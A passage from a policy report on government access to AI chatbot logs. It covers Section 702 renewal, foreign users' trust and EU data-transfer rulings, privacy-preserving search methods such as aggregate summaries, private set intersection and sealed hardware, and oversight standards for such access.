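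More than 25 civil society groups want Congress to keep Section 702 out of the defence bill, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew* (2026). They also want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before searching for Americans' messages. By 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had not decided whether to include the programme in the bill. On 4 December, *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported no decision since then.

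The expiry dates have been useful even though Congress has often renewed the law at the last moment. They led to the ban on collecting messages that merely mention a target and to the compulsory approval of FBI searches. They also allowed the telephone records system to end, although the administration wanted to keep the power after the NSA had stopped using it. But renewal can also expand a programme, as it did in 2024, when the law that tightened the FBI's rules also added drug trafficking to the programme's scope and widened the definition of covered companies.

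A law on access to AI logs should expire after a few years, and orders under it should end within a few months of that date instead of running for up to another year. Renewal should need a separate vote instead of being attached to a defence budget, which legislators who oppose the surveillance may still feel obliged to pass. The government should have to publish the latest court opinion and audit results at least two months before the vote, removing only details that would expose current investigations.

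## Estimating and limiting the loss of foreign trust

Most of the people who use American AI models live abroad. By Anthropic's count, the US accounted for about 22% of Claude use in August 2025. Foreigners have no vote on how US agencies treat their chats, but they can switch to another model, and their governments can push them to. When users leave, the provider loses revenue and its logs no longer capture what they do.

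In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from their German app stores, on the grounds that it sent users' data to China, where the authorities have extensive powers to obtain it. Italy's regulator had restricted the service that January. Europeans have better reasons to trust the US, whose courts sometimes rule against the government, but if a law gave a US agency standing access to AI logs, European regulators could make a similar argument about ChatGPT.

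The loss of visibility is easy to overlook. Take the earlier example of a provider with 10 million accounts, 100 of them dangerous, and suppose that 80% of both the dangerous and the harmless users live abroad. If a quarter of the foreign users left, 20 dangerous people would disappear from the logs. True flags would fall from 86 to about 68, and false flags from 100 to 80. Because 46% of flags would still be correct, an agency that watched only its success rate would not notice the loss.

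### Watching a network and cutting people off

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains why control of a network can drive its users away. International finance and the internet run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). The US Treasury searches messages from SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under Western sanctions. Countries that fear being watched or cut off have a reason to build a way around the hub.

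Such alternatives often fail. In 2019, France, Germany and the UK set up INSTEX, a company intended to let European firms trade with Iran despite US sanctions. It completed one transaction and closed in 2023. A payment network is useful only if other banks have joined it, which makes SWIFT very hard to replace.

An AI model does not have this advantage. A company can download an open-weight model and run it without persuading anyone else to switch, though the model will be a few months behind the best closed ones. American AI providers are therefore weaker hubs than SWIFT, and a government that relied on the SWIFT experience would probably underestimate how easily foreign customers could leave.

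### What foreigners gained after the Snowden disclosures

Edward Snowden's documents revealed in June 2013 that the NSA was collecting foreigners' messages from Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other American companies under Section 702. President Obama responded in January 2014 with Presidential Policy Directive 28 (PPD-28). It limited how long agencies could keep foreigners' personal information and with whom they could share it, with limits comparable to those for Americans. It also allowed agencies to use information collected in bulk for only six purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity. But PPD-28 did not cap how much the NSA could collect, and foreigners could not enforce its rules if they thought an agency had broken them.

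That omission mattered in Europe. EU law generally lets companies send personal data freely to another country only if that country protects the data about as well as the EU does. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that US protection fell short. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Safe Harbour, the agreement that had allowed the transfers. The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

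A second agreement, Privacy Shield, followed in 2016. It gave Europeans an ombudsperson at the US State Department to investigate their complaints. The Court struck down this agreement too, in 2020, because the ombudsperson could not bind the intelligence agencies and PPD-28 had created no rights that a court could enforce. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) says the Court struck down both agreements because US surveillance did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

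The US answered both objections in the White House's *Executive Order 14086* (2022). Intelligence agencies may now collect data only after judging that the collection is necessary for an approved intelligence priority and proportionate to it. They may collect in bulk only if targeted collection cannot reasonably obtain the information. They must also apply the same retention periods to foreigners' data as to comparable data about Americans.

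The order also created a complaints procedure. A teacher in Lyon who suspects that the NSA has read her chats can complain through France's data protection authority. A privacy official in the US intelligence service investigates and can order the agencies to remedy any violation. If she is dissatisfied, she can ask for a review by three judges of the new Data Protection Review Court, whose decision binds the agencies. The court appoints a lawyer with security clearance to argue her side. She will never learn whether anyone read her chats, because the order requires the same answer in every case: the review "either did not identify any covered violations" or led to a decision requiring a remedy.

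Only people in "qualifying states" can use this procedure. The US Attorney General designates these states, partly on the basis of how they treat Americans' data. So far the list covers the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, the UK and Switzerland. It excludes Brazil and India, although India had the second-largest share of Claude use in Anthropic's 2025 figures.

The order is also limited to signals intelligence, so it would not apply to a provider's voluntary referral or an ordinary police warrant, and it might not apply to a new programme run by a police agency. Even an intelligence agency could avoid the rules on bulk collection, which the order defines as collection without search terms or other identifiers. The agency could give a provider a list of phrases, take only the matching chats and call this targeted collection, although the provider's software would have searched everybody's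 conversations.

### A framework that depends on the president

The European Commission accepted the reforms in July 2023 and approved a third agreement, the Data Privacy Framework. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul it. He argued that the Data Protection Review Court depends on the US executive and that American agencies collect data in bulk without a judge's prior approval. The General Court dismissed his case in September 2025. According to Mondaq's *Appeal seeking annulment of the data privacy framework dismissed*, the General Court considered it sufficient that the review court can review bulk collection afterward. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which has yet to rule.

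The General Court assessed the EU-US Data Privacy Framework as of July 2023, so Latombe's defeat is weak evidence about conditions in Washington now. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, considered the framework politically fragile even after the ruling.

Executive Order 14086 gives the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) a say in choosing the review court's judges and encourages it to check every year whether complaints are handled properly. According to EPIC (2025), a US privacy group, the board announced on 27 January 2025 that the White House had removed its chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, and two other members, Ed Felten and Travis LeBlanc. The Record reports that Franklin was already due to leave. Only Beth Williams remained, too few for a quorum. Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, though its staff can continue work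 that the full board approved.

A federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the removal of Felten and LeBlanc was illegal, but the D.C. Circuit (2025) put the ruling on hold. It reasoned that the government would suffer more if wrongly reinstated officials exercised executive power than the officials would suffer by staying away. In November, *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) still urged the court to side with the members.

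The board says it is still working. A spokesperson quoted in Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) said its staff publish reports under rules that a full board adopted in October 2024. The board has also met the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, to discuss its role in the framework, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*. Its staff may well be doing careful work, but Europeans who wonder whether US agencies are obeying the order now have to rely on a board with one member, after the president dismissed her colleagues.

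The Supreme Court added to these doubts on 29 June 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without giving a reason. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* counts 259 references to it in the European Commission's decision. Schrems, who founded noyb, argues that no independent authorities remain in the US and that the EU should withdraw its approval. That goes too far, because on the same day the Court ruled against the administration over the firing of a Federal Reserve official (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

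EU and US officials say the Data Privacy Framework is safe. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission, who said the ruling chiefly concerns the framework's commercial side, not government access. She is right about the FTC's role, but noyb makes a better point about the review court. Its judges belong to the executive branch, and their independence rests on an order that the president can revoke at any time. A promise to foreign users about AI logs should therefore be in a statute.

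The future of Section 702 could affect foreigners more than any of these reforms. If Section 702 ends next March, a return to individual court orders would protect most foreign targets far better than PPD-28 or its successor did. Replacing it with an executive order would instead reduce trust, since foreigners would then depend on the president for both the surveillance rules and the safeguards.

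### Whether standing access would pass the European test

Both American and European rules require necessity and proportionality, but the European test is stricter. Executive Order 14086 allows collection that is necessary to advance an intelligence priority, even if other means are available. EU law allows interference with privacy only if it is strictly necessary.

Two rulings of the Court of Justice indicate how it might treat searches of AI logs. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it allowed automated analysis of everyone's traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when, but only during a genuine and serious threat to national security and only with review by a court or an independent body. In a 2022 case about airline passengers, it required a person to check every automatic match, after noting that at least five in six matches had proved wrong. The classifier in the earlier example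 has an even higher error rate, with more than 99 wrong flags in every 100.

Both cases concerned information less private than the text of a chat. The biggest obstacle is the 2015 ruling that ended Safe Harbour, which did concern content. The Court condemned general access to content, and agency staff would have such access if they could search and read any user's conversations.

Supporters of standing access can point to signs that European courts are becoming more flexible. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU's Court of Justice, accepted bulk interception in principle in 2021 but said an independent body should approve it beforehand. In September 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, proposed that countries could, under strict conditions, make companies keep everyone's traffic and location data. The Court of Justice of the European Union's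 *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises his main condition, a "genuinely watertight separation" of the categories of data, so that nobody can combine them to learn about a person's private life. He still found that several of the Belgian rules he was reviewing broke EU law.

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion alarmed the digital-rights campaigners Berthélémy and Lund. They expect it to help the Commission's own plans for mass retention, and their article, *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention* (2026), points out that the "targeted" retention in the Belgian law covers nearly the whole country. If the Court follows Szpunar, European governments will find it harder to object when the US requires AI companies to keep logs. But his condition cannot make chats safe to search, because a single conversation can contain a person's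 illness, address and marriage troubles, whereas phone numbers and locations reveal someone's private life only when somebody combines them.

A system that let an agency search everyone's chats for phrases it chose would therefore very probably fail the European test. A search would have a reasonable chance of passing if it started from a lead, targeted one of a few catastrophic harms, and an independent body approved it beforehand. The US would also have to explain why referrals and warrants were not enough. This would be easier for biological weapons, where waiting for a crime could be disastrous, than for school shootings.

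### What the Snowden disclosures cost American companies

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, forecast that US cloud companies would lose $22 billion to $35 billion over three years. It assumed that the companies would lose 10% of their foreign market in the better case and 20% in the worse one. It relied mainly on a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the US said they had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider. An analyst at Forrester, a research company, also counted other computing services and losses in other countries, and thought the total could reach $180 billion by 2016.

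Some American companies did lose business. Germany's government ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, and Brazil ordered $4.5 billion of Swedish fighter jets instead of Boeing's after learning that the NSA had spied on its president. But customers did not leave American cloud companies in large numbers. Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, from about $3 billion to $12 billion. Synergy Research Group found that European providers' share of their own cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, then stayed there. Amazon might have grown even faster without the disclosures, so its growth doesn't prove the forecasts entirely wrong. They are still a poor basis for predicting what log access would cost.

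Some losses would not appear in revenue. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell sharply after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance. Readers kept using Wikipedia but avoided subjects that might look suspicious. People who trusted a chatbot less might similarly keep their subscriptions but avoid sensitive questions.

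Legal costs are easier to observe. In 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for continuing to send Facebook users' data to the US under standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms that companies use when no general agreement applies. Duball reports that more than 3,700 organisations now take part in the Data Privacy Framework. If the Court of Justice struck down the framework, many would turn to the same clauses. Klingvall stresses that *Slaughter* does not affect those clauses, but a ruling against US surveillance could.

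Europe's public bodies are more willing to switch away from American suppliers than they were in 2013. The International Criminal Court decided in 2025 to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product, after the US imposed sanctions on its officials. In January 2026 France announced that its ministries would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French service by 2027. In a 2025 survey by Gartner, a research company, 61% of technology managers in Western Europe expected geopolitics to increase their reliance on local cloud providers. Respondents to such surveys often say they will leave and then stay, as most of the 2013 respondents did.

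There is no comparable count of customers lost by AI companies. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a European Commission package to develop local AI tools and computing infrastructure, and a group of British companies planning a "fully sovereign" frontier model. It also notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, a family of open models from China's Alibaba. These are mostly plans, and governments have announced many technology plans that came to little. But Singapore's choice illustrates how a country can depend less on American companies without training a leading model from scratch.

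As a rough estimate using the 2013 assumptions, a provider that earned half its revenue abroad and lost 10 to 20% of that would lose 5 to 10% of its total revenue. A large company could survive this. The lower figure seems more likely for searches that start from a lead and the higher one for open-ended access, though nobody has tested either. Banks, hospitals and governments would probably leave first because they hold other people's confidential information and can afford to run a model themselves.

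### The order that barred foreigners from two models

On 12 June 2026, the US government gave foreigners a different reason to distrust American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the US, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier AI models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and could not tell which users were American, so it switched the models off for everyone.

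The government feared that users could get around the safeguards and use the models for hacking. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026) defends the order because Chinese or Russian military intelligence services might have used the models. The Commerce Department restored access for some vetted users on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made progress on the safeguards.

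The eighteen-day loss of access worried allies. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over it. RUSI concluded that the order had shown that allied users could lose a frontier model overnight if Washington wished, and expected it to strengthen the push for local AI. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive at the G7 summit in France a few days after the order, but according to RUSI they did not discuss it. The sovereignty plans predate the order or have other causes, so they should not be used to measure the reaction to it.

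In Farrell and Newman's terms, the order used a chokepoint, while log access would use the panopticon effect. The foreign reaction is evidence of how much customers fear losing the service, but not of how they would respond to surveillance, which they would be less likely to notice. Still, a French hospital considering an American model has to weigh both risks, and a model on its own servers protects it from both. If a government had already frightened foreign customers by cutting them off, reading their logs would probably drive more of them away.

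Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could comply with such an order. A log that records nationality would make it easier for an agency to apply weaker rules to foreigners.

### Four ways to keep foreign users' trust

**Equal rules.** A law on AI logs could give foreigners and Americans the same protections, including the need for a lead, approval before a search and deadlines for deletion. Searches for a few kinds of catastrophic misuse should involve far fewer people than Section 702, where critics of extending a warrant rule to all targets fairly object that judges cannot approve hundreds of thousands of foreigners. In the earlier example, only 186 accounts remained after human review. Equal rules would also remove one reason for asking users their nationality.

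An intelligence agency could still obtain a foreigner's chats through Section 702. The law should at least forbid agencies from using Section 702 to avoid the law's own limits, for example by giving the NSA a name found in a log search so that the NSA can collect the rest of the account. American officials will dislike giving a foreign spy the same protection as a citizen, but they would keep their existing powers against a spy they had identified without a log search.

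**Joint review with allies.** One model is the SWIFT programme's European overseer and joint inspections, which the European Parliament won by voting down the first deal. An allied reviewer would reassure Europeans more than a complaints procedure whose answers give them no information. To prevent a gap in published reviews like the one since 2022, a new agreement should suspend access automatically if the reviewers miss a publication deadline. Joint review would do little for people in countries that lack the bargaining power to get their own reviewer.

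**Local storage.** Keeping Europeans' chats on European servers would not by itself stop a US demand for them. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, an American provider must hand over data it controls wherever the data is stored. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in 2025 that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. Local storage protects users from US demands only if a local company runs the servers and the American provider cannot read the data. In a repressive country, local storage would mainly help the local police get users' chats.

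**Access by the user's own state.** If a reviewer in California finds that a man in Munich is planning an attack, the German police can question him and a German court can control what they do. Sending the warning to Germany would also spare German users the feeling of being policed by a foreign agency. EU rules that took effect in August 2026 let European authorities order companies serving the EU to produce electronic evidence within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. But US law still generally prevents American companies from giving the text of chats directly to a foreign government unless it has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do.

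Some states would abuse such access. An Iranian dissident may use an American model because his government cannot read the log. The arrangement should cover only countries with independent courts and the same short list of crimes. It would still fail when the user's own government is behind the danger, as it might be with a virus project at a military laboratory.

For planned violence in a democracy, warning the user's own government is the best of the four remedies. For biological weapons and state hacking, that government may be unable or unwilling to act, so the US would do better to adopt equal rules by statute and let allied reviewers inspect the searches. Local storage would be expensive and would protect very few people, because an American company would still hold the keys.

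## Searching logs without handing them over

An agency can learn from usage logs that stay on the provider's servers. The provider can publish summaries of how people use its models or run the agency's queries itself. It can also compare its users with a list of suspects without either side seeing the other's list, or run searches inside sealed hardware that records every query. These arrangements limit who sees the data, but they don't make a search more accurate. For example, phone companies kept their own call records after 2015 but still sent the NSA incorrect phone numbers and records of unrelated people's calls.

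### Summaries of everyone's use

The best-documented summary tool is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. Claude first writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. The software converts each summary into numbers that represent its meaning and groups summaries with similar numbers. It drops groups with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Claude then writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final automated check removes any that still contain private information.

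Suppose a health ministry wants to know what people ask about growing bacteria. It might learn that 4,000 conversations in the sample were about laboratory methods, and that the number had risen by a third since the last model came out. The ministry would not learn who had those conversations, and the provider would learn only which topic interested the ministry.

In a test on 19,476 artificial chats, Clio sorted 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 10 million would cost roughly $5,000 at the same rate.

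The minimum group size hides individuals, including dangerous ones. If the minimum were 50 accounts, ten people trying to make the same toxin would be left out of the results or placed in a larger group with toxicology students. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for rule-breakers, they switch off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and they can trace results back to accounts. They found a network of accounts producing search-engine spam this way, although no single conversation broke the rules. A law that allowed "aggregate summaries" would have to specify the settings, because the same software can also identify people.

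Outside tests of Clio's privacy have had mixed results. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an audit in which specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from published summaries. They did link one group to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA* (2026), Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz extracted private medical details from a local copy of Clio loaded with chats from artificial patients, and they argue that only formal mathematical guarantees would be enough. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but impractical. The Imperial audit assumed an attacker with only public information, whereas an intelligence agency may have travel and phone records to compare with the summaries.

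Officials could also misread the results. Anthropic warns that Clio sometimes describes conversations too negatively, so it may label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". If officials ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one whether or not it exists.

Proposals for governments to use such data are still vague. Goemans and colleagues call for more exploration of monitoring after release, and Anthropic says policymakers should have more usage data. The nearest working example is a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote questions for Anthropic to run on Claude conversations. Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations and released only the totals and descriptions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) calls the process slow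 and resource-intensive. The researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations behind a category.

A government could use the same process to study false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues compared the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers with a second rating by Claude, group by group. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster does. An agency should see a list of such errors before it asks for any search that relies on a classifier.

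### Queries on the provider's machines

US banks already search their own records for the government under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury bureau, describes the steps:

1. An investigator certifies that there is credible evidence of money laundering or terrorist financing.
2. FinCEN posts the suspects' names, addresses and other identifying details on a secure website every two weeks.
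3. Each bank searches for accounts from the past 12 months and other transactions from the past six.
4. A bank that finds a match reports it within two weeks. A bank that finds nothing doesn't reply.
5. The investigator needs a subpoena or other legal process to obtain the bank's documents.

FinCEN had processed 8,125 requests by September 2025, of which 886 concerned terrorism. In an older FinCEN count, archived in 2013, 1,854 requests covering 19,686 subjects had produced 122,825 matches, about six per subject. Investigators had given feedback on fewer than half of those requests, so how many of the matches were useful is unknown.

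This would work well for AI providers when the police have a suspect but don't know which chatbot he uses. Each provider would search for his email address and phone number and report only whether he has an account. The police would then ask a judge for the chats. Nobody else's data would leave any company, but every provider would learn that he was under suspicion, including those he had never used. A provider might close his account and alert him. A search by name could also return an innocent person with the same name.

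Queries about what people write are much harder. The closest example is a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, which Anthropic built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for the nuclear arsenal. The NNSA prepared a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff were allowed to see. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts and showed the NNSA the results. The agency could therefore check the classifier without seeing any user's chats or revealing its own secrets.

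In those tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic then ran it on part of Claude's real traffic, where it flagged some conversations that were only about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

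Here the government supplies knowledge and the provider decides what to do about a flag. If the matches went straight to an agency, its officials would have opened the chats about the news. An overseer who checks the number of matches before their release could stop an overly broad query. The overseer would also have to look at earlier queries, because an agency could identify someone by combining several narrow ones.

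### Comparing two secret lists

An agency may refuse to give a provider a list of suspicious accounts because the list could reveal the agency's sources. Private set intersection avoids this problem by letting two parties find the entries their lists share while hiding the rest. *Private Set Intersection* (2019) gives an example in which one party holds a, b, c and d and the other holds a, c, e, f, g and h. They should learn that they share a and c, and nothing about each other's remaining entries.

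One common method relies on raising numbers to secret powers. Suppose an agency suspects Amir, Bea and Carl, and a provider's users are Bea, Dora, Emil and Farah.

1. Both sides turn account names into numbers with the same public formula. The suspects become 2, 3 and 4, and the users become 3, 6, 8 and 9.
2. The agency picks a secret power, 3. It raises each of its numbers to that power, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. It sends the provider 8, 4 and 18.
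3. The provider picks its own secret power, 5, and does the same to the numbers it has received. It returns 16, 12 and 3, in the same order.
4. The provider also applies its power to its users' numbers, shuffles the results and sends 16, 8, 13 and 2.
5. The agency applies its power to these and gets 2, 6, 12 and 8.

The number 12 now appears in both sets of results. It was second in the list the provider returned, so the agency knows that Bea has an account. The method works because the two powers can be applied in either order, so (3³)⁵ equals (3⁵)³. Anyone could guess the secrets in an example this small, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

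The agency also learns that the provider has four users, but not who the other three are. The provider learns only that the list has three names on it, and doesn't find out that Bea is one of them until the agency returns with a court order for her chats.

*Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* (Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford, 2016) adapted the idea to a real investigation. The FBI had obtained records of about 150,000 phones that had been near at least one of three bank robberies, and found one phone that had been near all three. The FBI caught a robber, but it also received the phone numbers of all the innocent people in the records. In the paper's safer version, several agencies each hold one of the keys and work through the encrypted records in turn, and they can reveal only the numbers that appear in every set. If the overlap is much larger than expected, any one agency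 can delete its key and stop the search.

Their software processed 150,000 records in 10.5 minutes on three servers. If the time grew in proportion, 10 million accounts would take about 12 hours on the same machines. Size may not be the main obstacle, since *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) cites a paper on handling lists of a billion entries.

The secrecy that protects the agency's sources also makes abuse easier. A provider that cannot read the list cannot object if the list includes every journalist in the country. An agency could also enter millions of email addresses to find out which ones belong to users of the service. An independent body would have to read the list before the search, limit its length and seal it so that the agency could not change it.

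The method suits email addresses, phone numbers and payment cards because they can be matched exactly. Changing one letter produces an unrelated number, so two questions that ask the same thing about a virus in different words would not match. The method could find an exact known prompt, such as the Sherlock Holmes question in the ChatGPT warrant. To search by meaning, the provider would first have to label each chat with a classifier, and the classifier's mistakes would carry over into the matches.

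### Sealed hardware and a record of every query

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. For a search, the provider would encrypt its logs with a key that works only inside the sealed part. An overseer would release the key only if a signed statement from the hardware showed that it was running the approved program. The agency would then send an encrypted query, and the program would run it on the logs and release only the matches.

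The program would also record who made each request, when, what they asked for and how many accounts matched. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone changed or deleted an old entry, the fingerprints after it would no longer match. The overseer would need to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint, since otherwise whoever ran the system could rewrite the whole record undetected.

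In this arrangement the agency learns the matches, while the provider may learn only that a query took place. Unlike private set intersection, sealed hardware can run any program, including a classifier that flags text based on its meaning. The signed statement proves which program ran, but not that the search was well designed or that its flags are right.

The hardware can fail too. Ansari considers the possibility that a state could compromise the manufacturer's keys or the system that issues the signed statements, which is a problem when the hardware is meant to control a state's own searches. Even a perfect record also misses searches that bypass it. For years, the FBI's software didn't record uses of its filter because it didn't treat them as searches.

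### Readiness and cost

Ansari's 2026 ratings are the most systematic evidence on readiness, though they only partly cover these arrangements. Of the twenty methods he rated, fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially, two should be ready within two or three years, two need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one is speculative. He places sealed hardware for running models in the two-to-three-year group. Google and Amazon already rent out sealed machines and Nvidia supports the technique on its AI chips, but none of the four companies he studied offered it through its model API in May 2026. Mathematical proofs that a model ran correctly would remove the need to trust a chip, but he places them in the five-to-ten-year group because producing them still takes far too much computation.

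None of the twenty is a Clio-style summary, a government query run by the provider, or private set intersection. Ansari assigned the ratings alone, mainly from companies' own documentation. A second person re-rated seven of them, agreed on five, and rated the other two more cautiously. A high rating means the underlying technology can be bought, not that it would satisfy a court or withstand a determined attacker.

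| Arrangement | Evidence of readiness | Published speed or cost | Could it find an unknown attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate summaries | In use at Anthropic; outside researchers piloted it in 2026 | About $49 per 100,000 chats, without staff time | No, with privacy settings on |
| Queries run by the provider | Banks do it for named suspects | Two weeks for a bank's answer | Only with a classifier |
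| Private set intersection | Working software for phone records | 10.5 minutes for 150,000 records | No |
| Sealed hardware with a query record | Machines on sale; not yet offered for AI models | None for searching chat logs | Only with a classifier |

The technology is therefore most mature for finding the accounts of people the police already suspect. Every workable option for finding unknown attackers still depends on a classifier.

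### What private processing would leave to search

Sealed hardware can also keep chats from the provider. WhatsApp already promises that the company cannot read conversations in its private AI mode. If other services did the same, a provider would still know who holds each account, how they pay, when they connect and from which IP address. According to Ansari, the large providers also count the tokens in every request and can trace requests to an account. A hacking campaign that made thousands of requests an hour might still stand out, but someone planning a shooting would look like any other user. Private set intersection would still work because it needs only the account list, but a warrant served on the provider would not produce the text of any chats.

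A model has to process a prompt to answer it, so the text exists inside the sealed hardware at least briefly. A classifier could check it there and release only an alert. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already limits what the company receives to the category and severity of a problem. But with only an alert, nobody can read the conversation to correct the classifier's mistakes. In the earlier example of 10 million accounts, human review removed about 99% of the false flags. A government would have to accept unreviewed alerts or require the system to release flagged chats to a reviewer. Releasing them would break the promise of privacy for thousands of people, nearly all of them harmless, but it is still better than sending police to investigate unreviewed alerts.

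### Whether privacy technology makes mass searching too easy

Critics can object that these methods make mass searching more acceptable without making it more accurate. People who wouldn't let officials read their chats might agree to let a sealed machine scan them. The scan would still cover all 10 million accounts and produce the same 10,000 false flags. Agencies might also run many more searches, because each one would take little effort and be hard to notice.

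*Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) defines a filtered dragnet as a search, such as DNA matching, that scans many people's data but shows the police only relevant details about someone who has very probably committed a crime. The article argues that such searches can protect privacy better than ordinary police work, because they clear people whom detectives would otherwise have investigated. But it warns that they may work too well. US law punishes so many minor acts so harshly that police who could detect all of them could choose whose lives to ruin. The article therefore argues that such searches should be allowed only if the police apply them evenly, and arrests only for serious wrongdoing.

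A search of chats for unknown attackers would not qualify as a filtered dragnet. The definition requires at least probable cause before the police see anything, and the classifier's flags are wrong far too often to meet that standard, so the filter would have to include the human reviewers. Even then, most flags would concern something a person might do, while the article is about crimes that have already happened.

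Supporters can reply that it matters who sees innocent people's data, even if the error rate stays the same. If the classifier's flags went directly to an agency, its officials would open about 10,000 harmless accounts, but they would open only about 100 if the provider's reviewers checked the flagged accounts first. The reviewers would still have read the other 9,900 people's chats, but they could not arrest those people, deny them a visa or pass their names to another agency.

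This reply is convincing for searches that start from a named suspect, where matching an email address involves little guesswork and nobody else's chats leave the company. It is much weaker for open-ended searches, because the main harm is to people who are wrongly flagged, and the technology does not reduce their number. An agency that wants such a search should first have the provider test the query on real logs and report how many of its flags were wrong. Sealed hardware would suit this test, since the agency would need only the totals.

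## Writing the terms of access and checking that they are kept

A government that decides to search usage logs has to turn its privacy promises into enforceable terms. It can start from two published standards: a political declaration by the world's main democracies and a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights.

### Two standards for government access

In December 2022, the EU and the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the *Declaration on Government Access to Personal Data Held by Private Sector Entities*, which contains seven principles. Access needs a basis in law and a legitimate aim, and the more it intrudes on privacy, the stricter the prior approval should be. Only authorised staff may handle the data, and only for as long as the law allows. The public should be able to read the rules and find out whether agencies obey them. Oversight bodies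 need money, staff and protection from interference, and people whose rights an agency violates need a remedy.

Propp (2023), in *Gentlemen’s Rules for Reading Each Other’s Mail*, calls the declaration a notable accomplishment but finds several gaps. It is not binding, it provides for "impartial" oversight where EU judges look for independence, and it sets no time limit on keeping data. His example of a good oversight body was the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which has since lost all but one of its members. CSISAC (2022), which represents civil society groups at the OECD, complained that it saw the final text only when it was published.

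For chatbots, the declaration's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover a provider's voluntary referral to the police or an agency's purchase of chats from a data broker. The members left voluntary disclosures and purchased data for later work.

The stricter standard comes from the European Court of Human Rights' *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about British intelligence copying and searching traffic from internet cables. The court allowed bulk interception but demanded "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the executive must approve each operation at the start, knowing its purpose and the kinds of search terms analysts will use. Before analysts search for an identifiable person, someone else must check their written reason. An independent authority must supervise every stage up to deletion, and an independent review must follow.

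Britain failed on three points. A minister had approved the interception, the applications did not list categories of search terms, and analysts could search for identifiable people without anyone else approving it first. The minister's certificate, which was supposed to limit what analysts could read, used descriptions as vague as "material providing intelligence on terrorism".

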